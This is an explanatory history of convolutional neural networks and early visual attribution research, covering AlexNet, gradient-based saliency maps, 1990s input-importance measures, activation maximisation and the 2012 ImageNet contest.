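# The return of convolutional neural networks and the rise of visual attribution research

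## How a convolutional network classifies an image, and what it means to explain the result

A convolutional neural network, or convnet, is a computer model that slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and produces a score for each class it can recognise, such as "leopard" or "cherry". Engineers were already using convnets to read characters in the 1990s, but they were widely adopted in computer vision only after 2012, when a convnet called AlexNet won the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC), a yearly contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. The designers of such a network know exactly how they trained it, but they cannot tell from its millions of internal numbers why it gave a photograph a particular label. Researchers in visual attribution try to explain the label by assigning each pixel or region of the image a share in, or an influence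 on, the classifier's output. The first widely used methods for convnets appeared in 2013, and nearly all of them reuse parts of the network itself.

### One image through the network

A computer receives a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. AlexNet takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and turns it into 1,000 numbers. It does this with five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, which together have about 60 million adjustable numbers, most of them weights (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*).

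A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer places a filter on one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the products plus a constant called the bias. The sum is the filter's response at that spot. The layer then moves the filter across the image, repeating the calculation at each new spot. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map.

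This simplified example uses a picture of six by six pixels, each with one brightness value. The picture shows a bright vertical bar on a dark background, and the bar stops short of the bottom edge. The filter has −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, and its bias is zero.

```
picture         filter        responses       after ReLU    after pooling

0 0 2 2 0 0     -1  0  1      6  6 -6 -6      6 6 0 0       6 0
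0 0 2 2 0 0     -1  0  1      6  6 -6 -6      6 6 0 0       4 0
0 0 2 2 0 0     -1  0  1      4  4 -4 -4      4 4 0 0
0 0 2 2 0 0                   2  2 -2 -2      2 2 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0 0
```

In the top left corner, the filter covers three columns of the picture. The first two hold zeros and add nothing. The third holds three 2s, each multiplied by a weight of 1, so the response is 6. A filter three pixels wide fits into a six-pixel row at 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 positions, so the feature map is four by four. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) derive this rule in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. The filter detects left-hand edges because its response is positive where the picture changes from dark to bright, left to right, and negative at the other side of the bar.

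The next step is the ReLU, the function max(x, 0), which keeps positive responses and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function like this between them, the layers would amount to a single linear formula, however many there were. Krizhevsky and his co-authors chose the ReLU because it made training faster. A small four-layer test network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with an older, S-shaped function.

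Max pooling then shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. In the toy case, the windows are two-by-two blocks, so four numbers remain. They show that there is a left-hand edge in the left half of the picture, stronger towards the top, but no longer show its exact position. If an object shifts by a pixel or so, the pooled values change little or not at all. This helps a classifier but makes it harder to trace a decision back to exact pixels.

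The filters come from training rather than being written by hand, and those in AlexNet's first layer detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour. That layer has 96 filters, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, which move four pixels at a time and yield 96 maps of 55 by 55. (The published sizes are slightly inconsistent, since a 224-pixel side gives 54.25 positions. *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)*, from the course notes for Stanford's CS231n, guesses that the network's first author padded the image with three extra pixels of zeros and did not mention it.) Each filter uses the same weights everywhere, on the assumption that an edge worth detecting in one place is worth detecting elsewhere. By the Stanford notes' calculation, the first layer would need more than 105 million parameters if every position had separate weights, and sharing them reduces this to 34,944.

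Filters in later layers run over the stack of feature maps from the previous layer, so their responses depend on larger patches of the photograph and on combinations of simpler patterns. The maps also get smaller. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) uses a close relative of AlexNet whose last convolutional layer outputs 256 maps of six by six, or 9,216 numbers. These go to the fully connected layers, where every unit has a weight for every number in the previous layer and the units are no longer arranged in a grid. The last of these layers outputs the class scores, one number for each class.

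A final function, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)), where S(c) is the score of class c and the sum runs over all classes k.

Suppose a network with three classes gives an image a score of 2 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox". The probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the "dog" score falls to −1 and the others stay the same, the probability of "cat" rises to 84%, even though its score is still 2. For this reason, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) bases its visualizations on the class score rather than the probability, and many later methods do the same.

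### Models that people can read, and models that they cannot

Some classifiers need no special method of explanation. A hospital might compute a risk score as 0.05 × age + 0.02 × resting heart rate − 4. For a patient of 60 with a heart rate of 80, age contributes 3.0 and heart rate 1.6, and the score is 0.6. Anyone can see from the formula what drove the result and what would change it.

In *Salience Maps*, a chapter of teaching notes, Bau (2024) names two properties that make this possible: the computation from inputs to output is simple, and each input has its own meaning. A deep network that takes pixels as input has neither property. The lack of meaningful inputs matters as much as the lack of a simple computation, because even a linear classifier would be hard to read if its inputs were pixels. The pixel in row 100, column 57 may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next,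 so a weight attached to it has no stable meaning.

Researchers disagree about how far linear models deserve their reputation for being easy to interpret. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that their weights can be fragile. For example, a model may link vaccination to a higher or lower risk of flu, depending on whether its other inputs include signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Lipton also suggests that a compact neural network could be more transparent than a linear model with many thousands of inputs, which nobody can hold in mind. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) supports the common view with a formal proof. It defines one class of models as more interpretable than another if certain questions about single decisions take less computation to answer. Under that definition, and on standard assumptions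 such as P ≠ NP, linear models and decision trees are strictly more interpretable than neural networks. A further result suggests that shallow networks are more interpretable than deep ones.

The two positions are compatible. The proof concerns how much computation it takes to find an answer, while Lipton questions whether a person can understand the model even when all of it is open to inspection. AlexNet is difficult in both respects.

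The remaining option is to train the network first and study it afterwards, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. According to Lipton, such an explanation may tell a user something useful without revealing the mechanism, much as people give reasons for their decisions without knowing what their neurons did. People's stated reasons can be sincere and plausible but wrong, and a picture meant to show what a network relied on may be wrong in the same way. The property it should have is called faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it looks.

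### The gradient and the backward pass

Most post-hoc methods for convnets rely on gradients, which are also calculated many times during training. A derivative measures how fast an output changes when one quantity changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. A gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each quantity.

The toy filter shows the two uses. Its top left response of 6 is the sum of nine products, each a weight times a pixel. Raising one of the bright pixels by 1 raises the response by 1, because the weight on that pixel is 1. Raising that weight by 1 instead raises the response by 2, because the pixel's brightness is 2. The derivative of the response with respect to a pixel is therefore the weight on it, and the derivative with respect to that weight is the pixel's brightness.

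A loss function measures how far the network's probabilities are from the correct label. Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight to adjust that weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. AlexNet's training went through 1.2 million photographs roughly 90 times. The network has 60 million weights, so testing each one separately would be impractical. The backward pass computes all the derivatives together. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time, multiplying at each layer by how strongly that layer's output depends on its input.

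Each part of the network has its own rule for passing a signal backward, and the early explanation methods differ largely in how they treat these rules.

- At a convolution, the signal goes back through the same filter weights. Dumoulin and Visin write out the case of a three-by-three filter on a four-by-four picture. The forward step multiplies the 16 pixels by a matrix, mostly zeros, and gives 4 responses; the backward step multiplies 4 numbers by the same matrix, transposed, and gives 16.
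- At a ReLU, the signal passes where the forward response was positive and stops where it was negative. In the toy picture, half of the sixteen responses let nothing through.
- At max pooling, the signal goes only to the position that held the largest value.

The gradient calculation can continue past the weights of the first layer to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues held the weights of a trained network fixed and computed the derivative of the class score, rather than the loss, with respect to every pixel of a photograph. One backward pass gave them a number for each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel changed a little.

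The derivative describes only the effect of a small change to a pixel. In a linear model it equals the weight, so it is the same for every input. In a convnet it varies from image to image and is accurate only close to the image where it was computed. A derivative of zero can also mislead. Where the toy filter gives −6, the ReLU outputs 0, and it still outputs 0 if a pixel changes slightly, so the derivative is zero. But the pixel is relevant, because a large enough change to the same patch would make the output positive.

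### Which pixels mattered, and what a unit responds to

Attribution identifies which parts of a particular photograph led a trained network to label it "dog". Feature visualisation shows what the network's "dog" score, or some unit in its fourth layer, responds to in general, usually through a synthetic image or a collection of examples. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues (2017) describe these as the two main threads of research into interpreting neural networks. They add that the vocabulary was still unsettled, and that some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

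The two purposes are easy to confuse because the same tools serve both, and the first papers pursued both at once. Simonyan and his co-authors used the derivative of the class score in two ways. To produce a general picture of a class, they started with a blank image and changed its pixels step by step to raise the score. To produce a saliency map, they left a photograph unchanged and recorded the derivative at each pixel. Zeiler and Fergus showed the patterns that excite a given feature map, and in the same paper covered parts of a photograph with a grey square to see when the probability of the correct class fell.

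The part of an image that most strongly activates a feature map may not be the part that most affects the classification. In one photograph of a car with lettering on it, the feature map with the strongest response in the last convolutional layer picked out the text, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The class score draws on many feature maps together, so someone who knew only what the strongest one responds to would have named the wrong part of the picture as the reason for the label.

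Attribution can mean two things, and the hospital's formula shows both. The weight of 0.05 is the influence of age, because one more year adds 0.05 to the score. The 3.0 points are age's share of this patient's result. Molnar's textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* similarly distinguishes methods that show whether changing a pixel would change the prediction from methods that divide up the difference between the predictions for this image and a reference image, such as a plain grey one. A share always depends on such a reference, or baseline. Age accounts for 3.0 points when the patient is compared with someone aged zero, but only 0.5 when the comparison is with a 50-year-old.

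Molnar also sorts the methods by how they compute their results. Some change parts of the image and run the network again, which works on any classifier because it needs only the output. Others compute a gradient, which requires access to the inside of the network but is usually much faster.

### The older meaning of "saliency"

Attribution research borrowed the term "saliency map" from vision science, where it had referred to a model of attention since the 1980s. *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention* (Itti and Koch, 2001) describes a map that records how conspicuous each part of a scene is. This depends heavily on the surroundings, so a red berry stands out among green leaves but not in a bowl of other red berries. Such a map is meant to predict where a person or an animal will look, which researchers can check directly. According to *Computational models* (2015), a review of this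 work, the most common test compares the map with the recorded eye movements of viewers who saw the same images.

When Simonyan and his co-authors wrote of a "class saliency map" in 2013, they used "saliency" to mean a pixel's effect on a network's score for a class. Each map is specific to one trained network and one class, so a different class gives a different map of the same photograph. The berry may catch every human eye and have no effect on the score for "leopard". The map also can't be checked as eye-tracking can check a prediction of where people look, because there is no independent record of which pixels a network used. This newer sense of "saliency" has since become the usual one in writing on classifiers, alongside many near-synonyms, including "sensitivity map", "pixel attribution map" and "feature relevance".

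## Explaining neural networks and classifiers before 2012

The main ideas behind visual attribution are older than AlexNet. In the 1990s, researchers and programmers were measuring how much each input mattered to a small neural network, and one group published "saliency maps" of a network trained on brain scans. By 2010, others had defined an explanation as the gradient of a classifier's output and used gradients to synthesise an image for a single unit. Few of these people worked on recognising photographs, and none of the networks they explained was a convnet.

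### Inputs and weights in the 1990s

A user of an expert system can look up which rules led to a conclusion, but a neural network stores only weights. *Neural Nets Tell Why* (Klimasauskas, 1991), a magazine article for programmers, offered sensitivity analysis, a method from statistics, as a substitute. The program adds a small amount to one input and runs the network, then subtracts the same amount from the original value and runs it again. It divides the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input, and repeats this for every other input.

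His example is an imaginary network that scores credit applications and refuses any that score below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.3. With 10% more income the score would be 0.60, and with 10% less it would be 0.15, so the score rises by an average of 0.0225 for each 1% increase in income. It falls by 0.0075 for each 1% increase in expenses, and owning a home instead of renting adds only 0.01. Income is therefore the main reason for the refusal.

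This procedure approximates the gradient one input at a time, which is practical for the few inputs on a credit form. AlexNet has 150,528 inputs, so the procedure would take more than 300,000 runs of the network for one photograph, whereas a single backward pass computes the whole gradient.

Klimasauskas also trained a real network, with three inputs, five hidden units and two outputs. Its output was sensitive to input changes near the border between two answers and hardly changed elsewhere. He warned that an input with no effect at its present value might still matter a great deal in combination with other values, a weakness that gradient methods for convnets share. He suggested enlarging the change to the input until the output changed.

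Other researchers used a network's weights to measure how important each input was. G. D. Garson published the best-known of these measures in 1991. R-bloggers' *Variable importance in neural networks* (2013) explains that the analyst tallies all the weights connecting an input to the output through the hidden layer, then scales the total against those of the other inputs to give each input a score between zero and one. The score has no sign, so it cannot show whether an input raises or lowers the output, and an input can look important even when two strong paths from it cancel each other out. The method is also limited to small networks, and the version in R Documentation's *garson {NeuralNetTools}* accepts only one hidden layer and one output.

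Garson's measure became the most common one in ecology, but it came last in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (2004), which tested methods on simulated data where the true ranking of the inputs was known. The average similarity to the true ranking was 0.92 for the best method and ranged from 0.28 (Garson's) to 0.74 for the others.

Garson's number describes the network as a whole, so a bank could not use it to tell one applicant why she was refused. Rule extraction, a third line of work, had the same limitation. It aimed to turn the weights into statements that people could read. Alexander and Mozer's *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction* matched weights to templates, each corresponding to a symbolic expression. Such rules are useful when the inputs have names, like income or age, but not when they are pixels.

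The closest forerunner of later attribution maps came from brain imaging. In *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) trained small networks on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which measure brain activity in three dimensions. They used two sets of 64 scans, each set from eight people scanned eight times. One network predicted how often the subjects were moving their eyes, and the other classified them as resting or tapping their fingers. Each scan had 128 by 128 by 48 volume elements, or voxels, and the researchers kept 34,863 of them after masking.

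They defined the saliency of a voxel as the rise in the network's training loss when that voxel is removed:

saliency of voxel i = loss without voxel i − loss with all voxels

Strictly, this means retraining the network once for every voxel. To avoid that, they assumed that removing one voxel among thousands of closely correlated ones would hardly affect the best weights, and estimated the change in loss from its derivatives. The estimates looked almost identical to directly computed values. However, the researchers had not retrained the network for those values either, so the comparison supports using derivatives but not the assumption about the weights.

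The eye-movement map highlighted the visual cortex, as other analyses of the same scans had done, and the finger-tapping map highlighted the area that controls movement. Each map adds up the effect of a voxel over all the training scans, so it shows which parts of the brain the model relied on in general but cannot explain its answer for a particular scan. Mørch and co-authors took the word "saliency" from Optimal Brain Damage, a method for deciding which weights to delete from a network, not from the saliency maps of vision science. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used the same term in 2013 without citing Mørch and co-authors.

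### The gradient as an explanation of one decision

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, set out to explain single predictions by any classifier. They complained that existing methods, including those for neural networks, ranked the inputs for a whole dataset, and that only decision trees explained individual cases. Klimasauskas's article shows that this claim was too strong, and their survey of related work lists several methods from the 2000s that measured how one prediction changed when inputs were altered or left out. They added a general definition and a substantial test.

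For a classifier with two classes, let p(x) be the probability it gives to the positive class for input x. The explanation vector for a particular input x₀ is the gradient of that probability:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

The sign of each entry shows whether raising that input would raise or lower the probability, and the entry's size shows how strongly. With more than two classes, the method uses the gradient of the probability that the prediction is wrong, which reverses the signs.

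A toy problem shows why an explanation of one case can differ from a ranking of features for the whole dataset. The positive examples fill a right-angled triangle on a plane, and a classifier must separate them from the points outside. Over the whole plane, the horizontal and vertical coordinates are equally important. But near either of the two short sides only one coordinate matters, and near the sloping side both do.

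Many classifiers give a label without a probability, so they have no p(x) to differentiate. For these, Baehrens and his co-authors built a stand-in from data points labelled by the original classifier. Its probability for class c at x is the share of nearby points that carry the label c, with a bell-shaped function k giving closer points more weight:

p̂(c | x) = Σ k(x − xᵢ) over points labelled c / Σ k(x − xᵢ) over all points

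They chose the width of k so that the stand-in's labels differed from the original's as rarely as possible, and then took the stand-in's gradient. Using a stand-in makes the method applicable to any classifier, but the explanations are somewhat less faithful. They note that two classifiers whose labels always match receive the same explanation, even if they reach those labels in quite different ways.

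They tried the method on three classifiers:

- **Flowers.** A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an example by the known examples most like it, separated one species of iris from two others on the basis of four measurements. It made 4 mistakes on 50 test flowers. The explanation vectors showed that one of the other species differed by having smaller petals and the other by having larger ones. Averaging over the two would have hidden both reasons.
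- **Handwritten digits.** A support vector machine, a widely used classifier that looks for the best dividing boundary between classes, learned to tell 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. Its test error was 5%, and the stand-in disagreed with it on 2% of the test images. Displayed as an image, the vector for a 2 often marked the strokes that would turn it into an 8.
- **Chemical compounds.** A Gaussian process classifier, which does produce probabilities, predicted whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. It learned from 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, and the researchers computed explanations for another 4,512.

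The digit explanations are the closest to later work on photographs, since each one gives a value to every pixel of one image. When the researchers altered a digit step by step in the direction of its vector, some 2s turned into 8s, but many 8s never became 2s. The vectors were also less distinct on test images than on training images.

The chemical experiment provided stronger evidence, because chemists already knew which substructures tend to cause mutations and the classifier had not been given that list. Nine of ten such substructures had mostly positive gradients, and all five that are known to counteract them had negative ones. In a ranking of all 142 features by average gradient, the nine had a mean rank of 19 and the five a mean rank of 138. The tenth substructure, which ranked 81st, occurred in very few compounds, so the classifier had little chance to learn its effect. The vectors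 also reproduced an exception that chemists had described in 1983 and that a single importance score for each feature could not have shown. A group called an epoxide generally makes a compound mutagenic, but not if the compound is a steroid.

Comparing the gradients with known chemistry tests the classifier and the explanation together, since the two could match only if the model had learned the right facts and the gradients reflected them. If the model is wrong about the chemistry, a faithful explanation should be wrong too. Baehrens and his co-authors stress that their vectors follow the model, whether or not it is correct.

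The paper also describes where the method fails. Where the probability is at its peak, the gradient is zero and does not show which input matters. Second derivatives can then show which input matters, but not in which direction, and they do not help if the probability is completely flat. An outlier in the training data distorts the gradient even more than it distorts the prediction, so the paper suggests averaging the gradients over a small region around the input.

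In 2013 Simonyan and colleagues wrote that Baehrens and his co-authors had applied "a similar technique" to Bayesian classification. The description is accurate but narrow, since two of the three classifiers Baehrens's group used were not Bayesian. Both methods take the derivative of a classifier's output with respect to the input at one example. Simonyan's group used the class score instead of the probability, and could compute the derivative directly from the network without approximating it with another model.

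### Synthesising an image for one unit

While Baehrens and colleagues were explaining decisions, a group in Montreal studied what the units of a deep network respond to. Researchers could display first-layer filters as small images because those weights apply directly to pixels. The weights of later layers apply to the outputs of other units, so displaying them shows nothing recognisable. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) therefore looked for the input image that activates a unit most strongly.

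They could have searched the dataset for the images with the highest activations, but that leaves a person to guess what the images have in common and which part of each one excited the unit. Instead they treated the search as an optimisation problem:

x* = the image x that maximises h(x), with the length of x fixed

Here h(x) is the unit's activation, and the image's length is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. Without the limit on length, making the pixel values larger would often raise the activation. The procedure, which they named activation maximisation, starts from random pixels and keeps the network's weights fixed. It computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, moves the pixels a small step in that direction, rescales the image to the average length of the training images, and repeats until the activation stops rising.

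Erhan and his co-authors in Montreal applied this to two kinds of network that learn without labels. In a Deep Belief Net, each layer learns a statistical model of the output of the layer below, and the finished network can generate new images. In a Stacked Denoising Auto-Encoder, each layer learns to restore an input corrupted with noise. The researchers used 2.5 million distorted versions of handwritten digits, at 28 by 28 pixels, and 100,000 patches of natural images, at 12 by 12. Training layer by layer without labels had made deep networks practical in 2006, and the deconvolutional networks that Zeiler, Fergus and their co-authors published in 2010 and 2011 also learned without labels.

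Most of the nine random starts for a unit led to roughly the same pattern. The researchers had expected different images, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a complicated function of the pixels. An image optimised for one unit generally excited that unit much more than the others. The images for third-layer units in the digit networks resembled parts of digits or whole "pseudo-digits", and some higher units in the networks trained on natural images responded to corners.

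The paper compares activation maximisation with two other techniques. The first holds a unit of the Deep Belief Net "on" and has the network generate images. On the digit data, the average of these images almost always looked like a digit, possibly because many other units help generate the images. The second, which Lee and colleagues published in 2008, sums the previous layer's filters, weighted by their connection strengths to the unit. It is quick, but it ignores the nonlinear functions between layers, and it recovered only parts of the patterns that activation maximisation found. Erhan and his co-authors preferred the sharper images from activation maximisation, but acknowledged that they had no objective measure for comparing the three techniques.

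The method failed when they enlarged the natural image patches from 12 by 12 to 20 by 20 pixels, with different starting points no longer leading to the same image. They suspected that it had worked earlier because digits and tiny patches are so simple, but thought that convolutional versions of deep networks might make it usable on larger images.

Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, soon obtained recognisable results at a far larger scale. They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections to reconstruct 10 million 200-by-200-pixel frames from YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines. As in a convnet, each unit responded to a small region of the image, but the network did not share weights between regions.

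The network was trained without labels, so no unit was assigned to faces in advance. To find one that responded to faces, the researchers tested each unit on 37,000 images, about a third of them faces. The best unit distinguished faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face" and 74% for the best of 100,000 simple filters. The unit's accuracy is somewhat inflated because they chose the unit, and the best of 20 thresholds for it, using the same images on which they measured its accuracy. A control experiment gives more reason to think the unit had learned about faces. When they trained the network without the images in which a face detector had found a face, the best accuracy fell to 72.5%. They also found units for cat faces and human bodies, with accuracies of about 75% and 77%.

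Le and his co-authors then displayed the 48 test images that activated the face unit most strongly, and used activation maximisation to synthesise an image that would activate it as strongly as possible. The synthesised image looked like a face, and the same procedure produced a cat's face and a human body for the other two units. They presented the two visualisations as complementary, because the top test images may partly reflect noise and the optimisation may stop at a local maximum.

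Simonyan's group later pointed out that Le's team needed a separate set of labelled images to find the unit for a given class. A network trained with labels has an output for each class, so in 2013 Simonyan's group could synthesise images for ImageNet classes directly.

### Why the work stayed small

One possible reason is that few organisations used neural networks, so few people needed to explain them. The evidence for this is mixed. Klimasauskas's company sold neural-network software at $99 and $1,895 in 1991, and convnets were reading characters in the same decade. There was also some demand for explanations. A patent, *Neural network having expert system functionality*, gives loan decisions as an example and states that a refusal requires an explanation in terms of the applicant's data. Ecologists regularly used importance measures for networks. But in both fields the inputs were a modest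 number of named quantities, so a map of pixels would not have been useful.

The small size of the images is a better explanation. Le and his co-authors described 32 by 32 pixels as typical for deep learning at the time, and Baehrens's digits were half as wide. In a picture that small, the object usually fills the frame, so a map of the relevant region adds little. There was also little to find inside the networks. According to Le's team, most methods that learned features without labels had learned to detect only edges or blobs, partly because training took so long that researchers cut down both their networks and their data. Mørch's scans were much larger, at almost 35,000 voxels, but the researchers reduced each one to at most 64 numbers before giving it to the network.

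With rival classifiers available, researchers also had little reason to concentrate on neural networks. Baehrens and his co-authors wanted to explain classifiers that people used, and none of their three examples was a neural network. They chose Gaussian processes for the chemical data partly because these were among the best methods in drug discovery. By 2011, neural networks were more competitive in image recognition. On a version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, the best published method used hand-designed features and reached 16.7% accuracy. Le's network reached 16.1% when trained only on labelled images and 19.2% when it first learned from unlabelled ones. On about 22,000 categories it was well ahead, with 15.8% against 9.3%.

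Even so, strong research groups still commonly used other methods. In 2012 Simonyan's group at Oxford entered the ILSVRC task of locating objects with a system that used Fisher vectors, a hand-designed summary of local image features, and models of object parts. The group had no convnet to explain until 2013.

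## The 2012 ImageNet result and the demand for explanation

Three researchers at the University of Toronto won the classification task of ILSVRC 2012 using convnets, with over a third fewer errors than the best of the older systems. Convnets were by then more than twenty years old, and most computer vision researchers had stopped paying attention to them. Simonyan's group at Oxford, which came third with a hand-designed system, had switched to convnets by the following year because of this result.

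### Convnets before 2012

In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima described the neocognitron, a layered network that, like a convnet, repeats small pattern detectors across an image. It learned without labels. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs used the backward pass to train a similar network on labelled examples, and in 1989 reported that it could read handwritten digits from American postcodes. By the mid-1990s banks were using LeCun's networks to process cheques. At one point a LeCun system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to a book by Cade Metz quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

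The same approach did poorly on larger and more complex images. A network that LeCun described in 1998 had 60,000 adjustable numbers, a thousandth of AlexNet's total. Understanding AI argues that he could not have trained anything as large as AlexNet in the early 1990s, because no chip was fast enough and collecting the images would have cost far too much.

Neural networks also faced a theoretical objection. Support vector machines, which became popular after 1992, have a convex loss, which is like a landscape with a single valley, so a training method that keeps moving downhill will reach the bottom. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so training can end in a poor one. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history that draws on three anonymous interviews with French computer scientists, describes how critics held this against neural networks for years. Between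 1995 and 2007, conferences often rejected papers on neural networks, and funding was scarce. One interviewee recalled that only five laboratories in the world could get such networks to train.

LeCun replied to the critics in 2007 with a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?". He argued that when a method works without a theoretical guarantee, the theory is at fault. In Cardon and colleagues' account, the two sides were arguing about guarantees for training, not about why a network gave a particular image a particular label.

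### Features that people designed

The usual alternative in computer vision was to have experts decide what to measure in an image and leave only the final decision to a learning algorithm. In lecture slides, LeCun (2013) wrote that this approach dominated object recognition from 2006 to 2012. He divided it into a fixed first stage, a middle stage that learns from unlabelled data, and a classifier that learns from labels.

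The best-known choices for the first stage were SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) and HOG (histogram of oriented gradients). SIFT divides a small patch of the image into 16 cells and measures the strength of the edges in eight directions in each cell, which gives 128 numbers describing the patch. HOG takes similar measurements over a regular grid that covers a whole object. Both discard exact brightness because a chair keeps its shape when the lighting changes. The designers could give similar reasons for most of their choices.

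Oxford's 2012 entry, which the team described for ImageNet's results page, processed images in several steps after extracting local features. The software first computed SIFT descriptors and colour statistics from densely spaced patches at several sizes. It then compared them with a 1,024-component statistical model of patches. Two Fisher vectors, one for SIFT and one for colour, recorded how each image's patches differed from the model, using about 135,000 numbers each. A separate linear support vector machine for each of the 1,000 classes then computed its score as a weighted sum of all these numbers.

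This approach suited small datasets. PASCAL VOC, the main recognition contest before ILSVRC, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010. A network with millions of weights could have memorised so few images without learning anything general, whereas SIFT needed no labelled images. But designing a feature extractor took a lot of expert work, as LeCun pointed out in his slides.

### Labelled photographs and graphics cards

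Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, began building ImageNet in 2007. She took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and searched the web for pictures of each one. People then had to check the pictures, which Li and her student Jia Deng calculated would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. The team instead hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and finished in about two years, with three people looking at each image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014.

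ImageNet attracted little interest at first. It got a poster rather than a talk at the main computer vision conference of 2009, and Li set up the yearly contest partly to publicise it. The organisers' slides for the 2012 contest, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), list 1,281,167 training photographs, with between 732 and 1,300 for each of the 1,000 classes. Of these classes, 130 are dogs or other canines, which helps to explain why so many examples in later attribution papers are dogs.

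Contestants had to label another 100,000 photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. A program could make five guesses for each, and it scored an error only if none was the official label. ImageNet (2012) allowed five guesses because a photograph has one official label but may show several objects, and a program should not lose marks for naming one of the others.

Systems based on support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with top-5 errors of about 28% and 26%. According to Understanding AI, which draws on her memoir, Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too hard for the algorithms of the time.

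Training a large convnet on so many photographs also required faster computers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games, carry out many small calculations at once, which is what applying a convnet's filters involves. In 2006 the chip-maker Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform that lets programmers use its GPUs for calculations other than graphics.

Dan Cireșan and his colleagues at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, were among the first to show what GPUs made possible for convnets. In 2011 they had a deep convnet running 60 times faster on GPUs than on an ordinary processor. Between May 2011 and September 2012 their networks won four image contests, on Chinese handwriting, traffic signs and two kinds of microscope image. Zeiler and Fergus cite the group's results on two other datasets, alongside AlexNet, when describing the renewed interest in convnets. The revival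 had begun before AlexNet, but it had not yet reached the contests that most vision researchers cared about. Many of them regarded datasets of small images, such as CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels), as toys.

Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto team, knew he had to succeed on a test that computer vision researchers accepted. In 2011 he asked Jitendra Malik, a prominent computer vision researcher who was sceptical of neural networks, what would convince him that they were the future. Malik suggested PASCAL VOC. Hinton thought it was too small, so Malik proposed ImageNet.

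### Training AlexNet

Hinton's student Alex Krizhevsky had already written software for training small convnets on one GPU, and another student, Ilya Sutskever, persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky trained the network on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, which sold for about $500 each. Each card had only three gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so he split most of the layers between the two. Training took about a week. Le and his co-authors had used 1,000 machines for their larger network the year before.

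All of AlexNet's filters started as random numbers. With 60 million numbers to adjust and only 1.2 million photographs, the network could learn peculiarities of the training images that do not carry over to new ones, a problem called overfitting. The team's workshop slides for *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* admit that it "overfits a lot". They describe two remedies:

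- **More varied images.** The team reduced each photograph to 256 by 256 pixels and trained on random pieces of 224 by 224, as well as on their mirror images, so the network rarely received exactly the same input twice.
- **Dropout.** Every time a training image went through the network, each unit in the two hidden fully connected layers had a 50% chance of being switched off. A unit therefore could not depend on the presence of particular other units, and had to learn something useful alongside many different combinations of them.

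Dropout was new in 2012, and the ReLU had only recently come into use in deep networks. Convolutional filters, pooling and backpropagation all dated from before 2000. Zeiler and Fergus attributed the return of convnets to larger labelled datasets, GPUs, and better ways of preventing overfitting, such as dropout.

Attribution maps could also show more on ImageNet photographs than on small pictures of digits. A photograph may show a dog on a lawn beside a ball, and a network could use any of the three to predict the label "dog".

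### Two error rates from one contest

Writers give AlexNet's top-5 error in the contest as either 15.3% or 16.4%. Both are official results, for different entries from the Toronto team, which called itself SuperVision. The table lists the team's two entries and the best entry from each of the next four teams, from ImageNet's results.

| Team | Method | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision (Toronto) | Seven convnets, two of them pretrained on extra ImageNet images | 15.3% |
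| SuperVision (Toronto) | Five convnets, contest images only | 16.4% |
| ISI (Tokyo) | Fisher vectors from four kinds of feature | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors and object detectors | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Fisher vectors | 27.1% |
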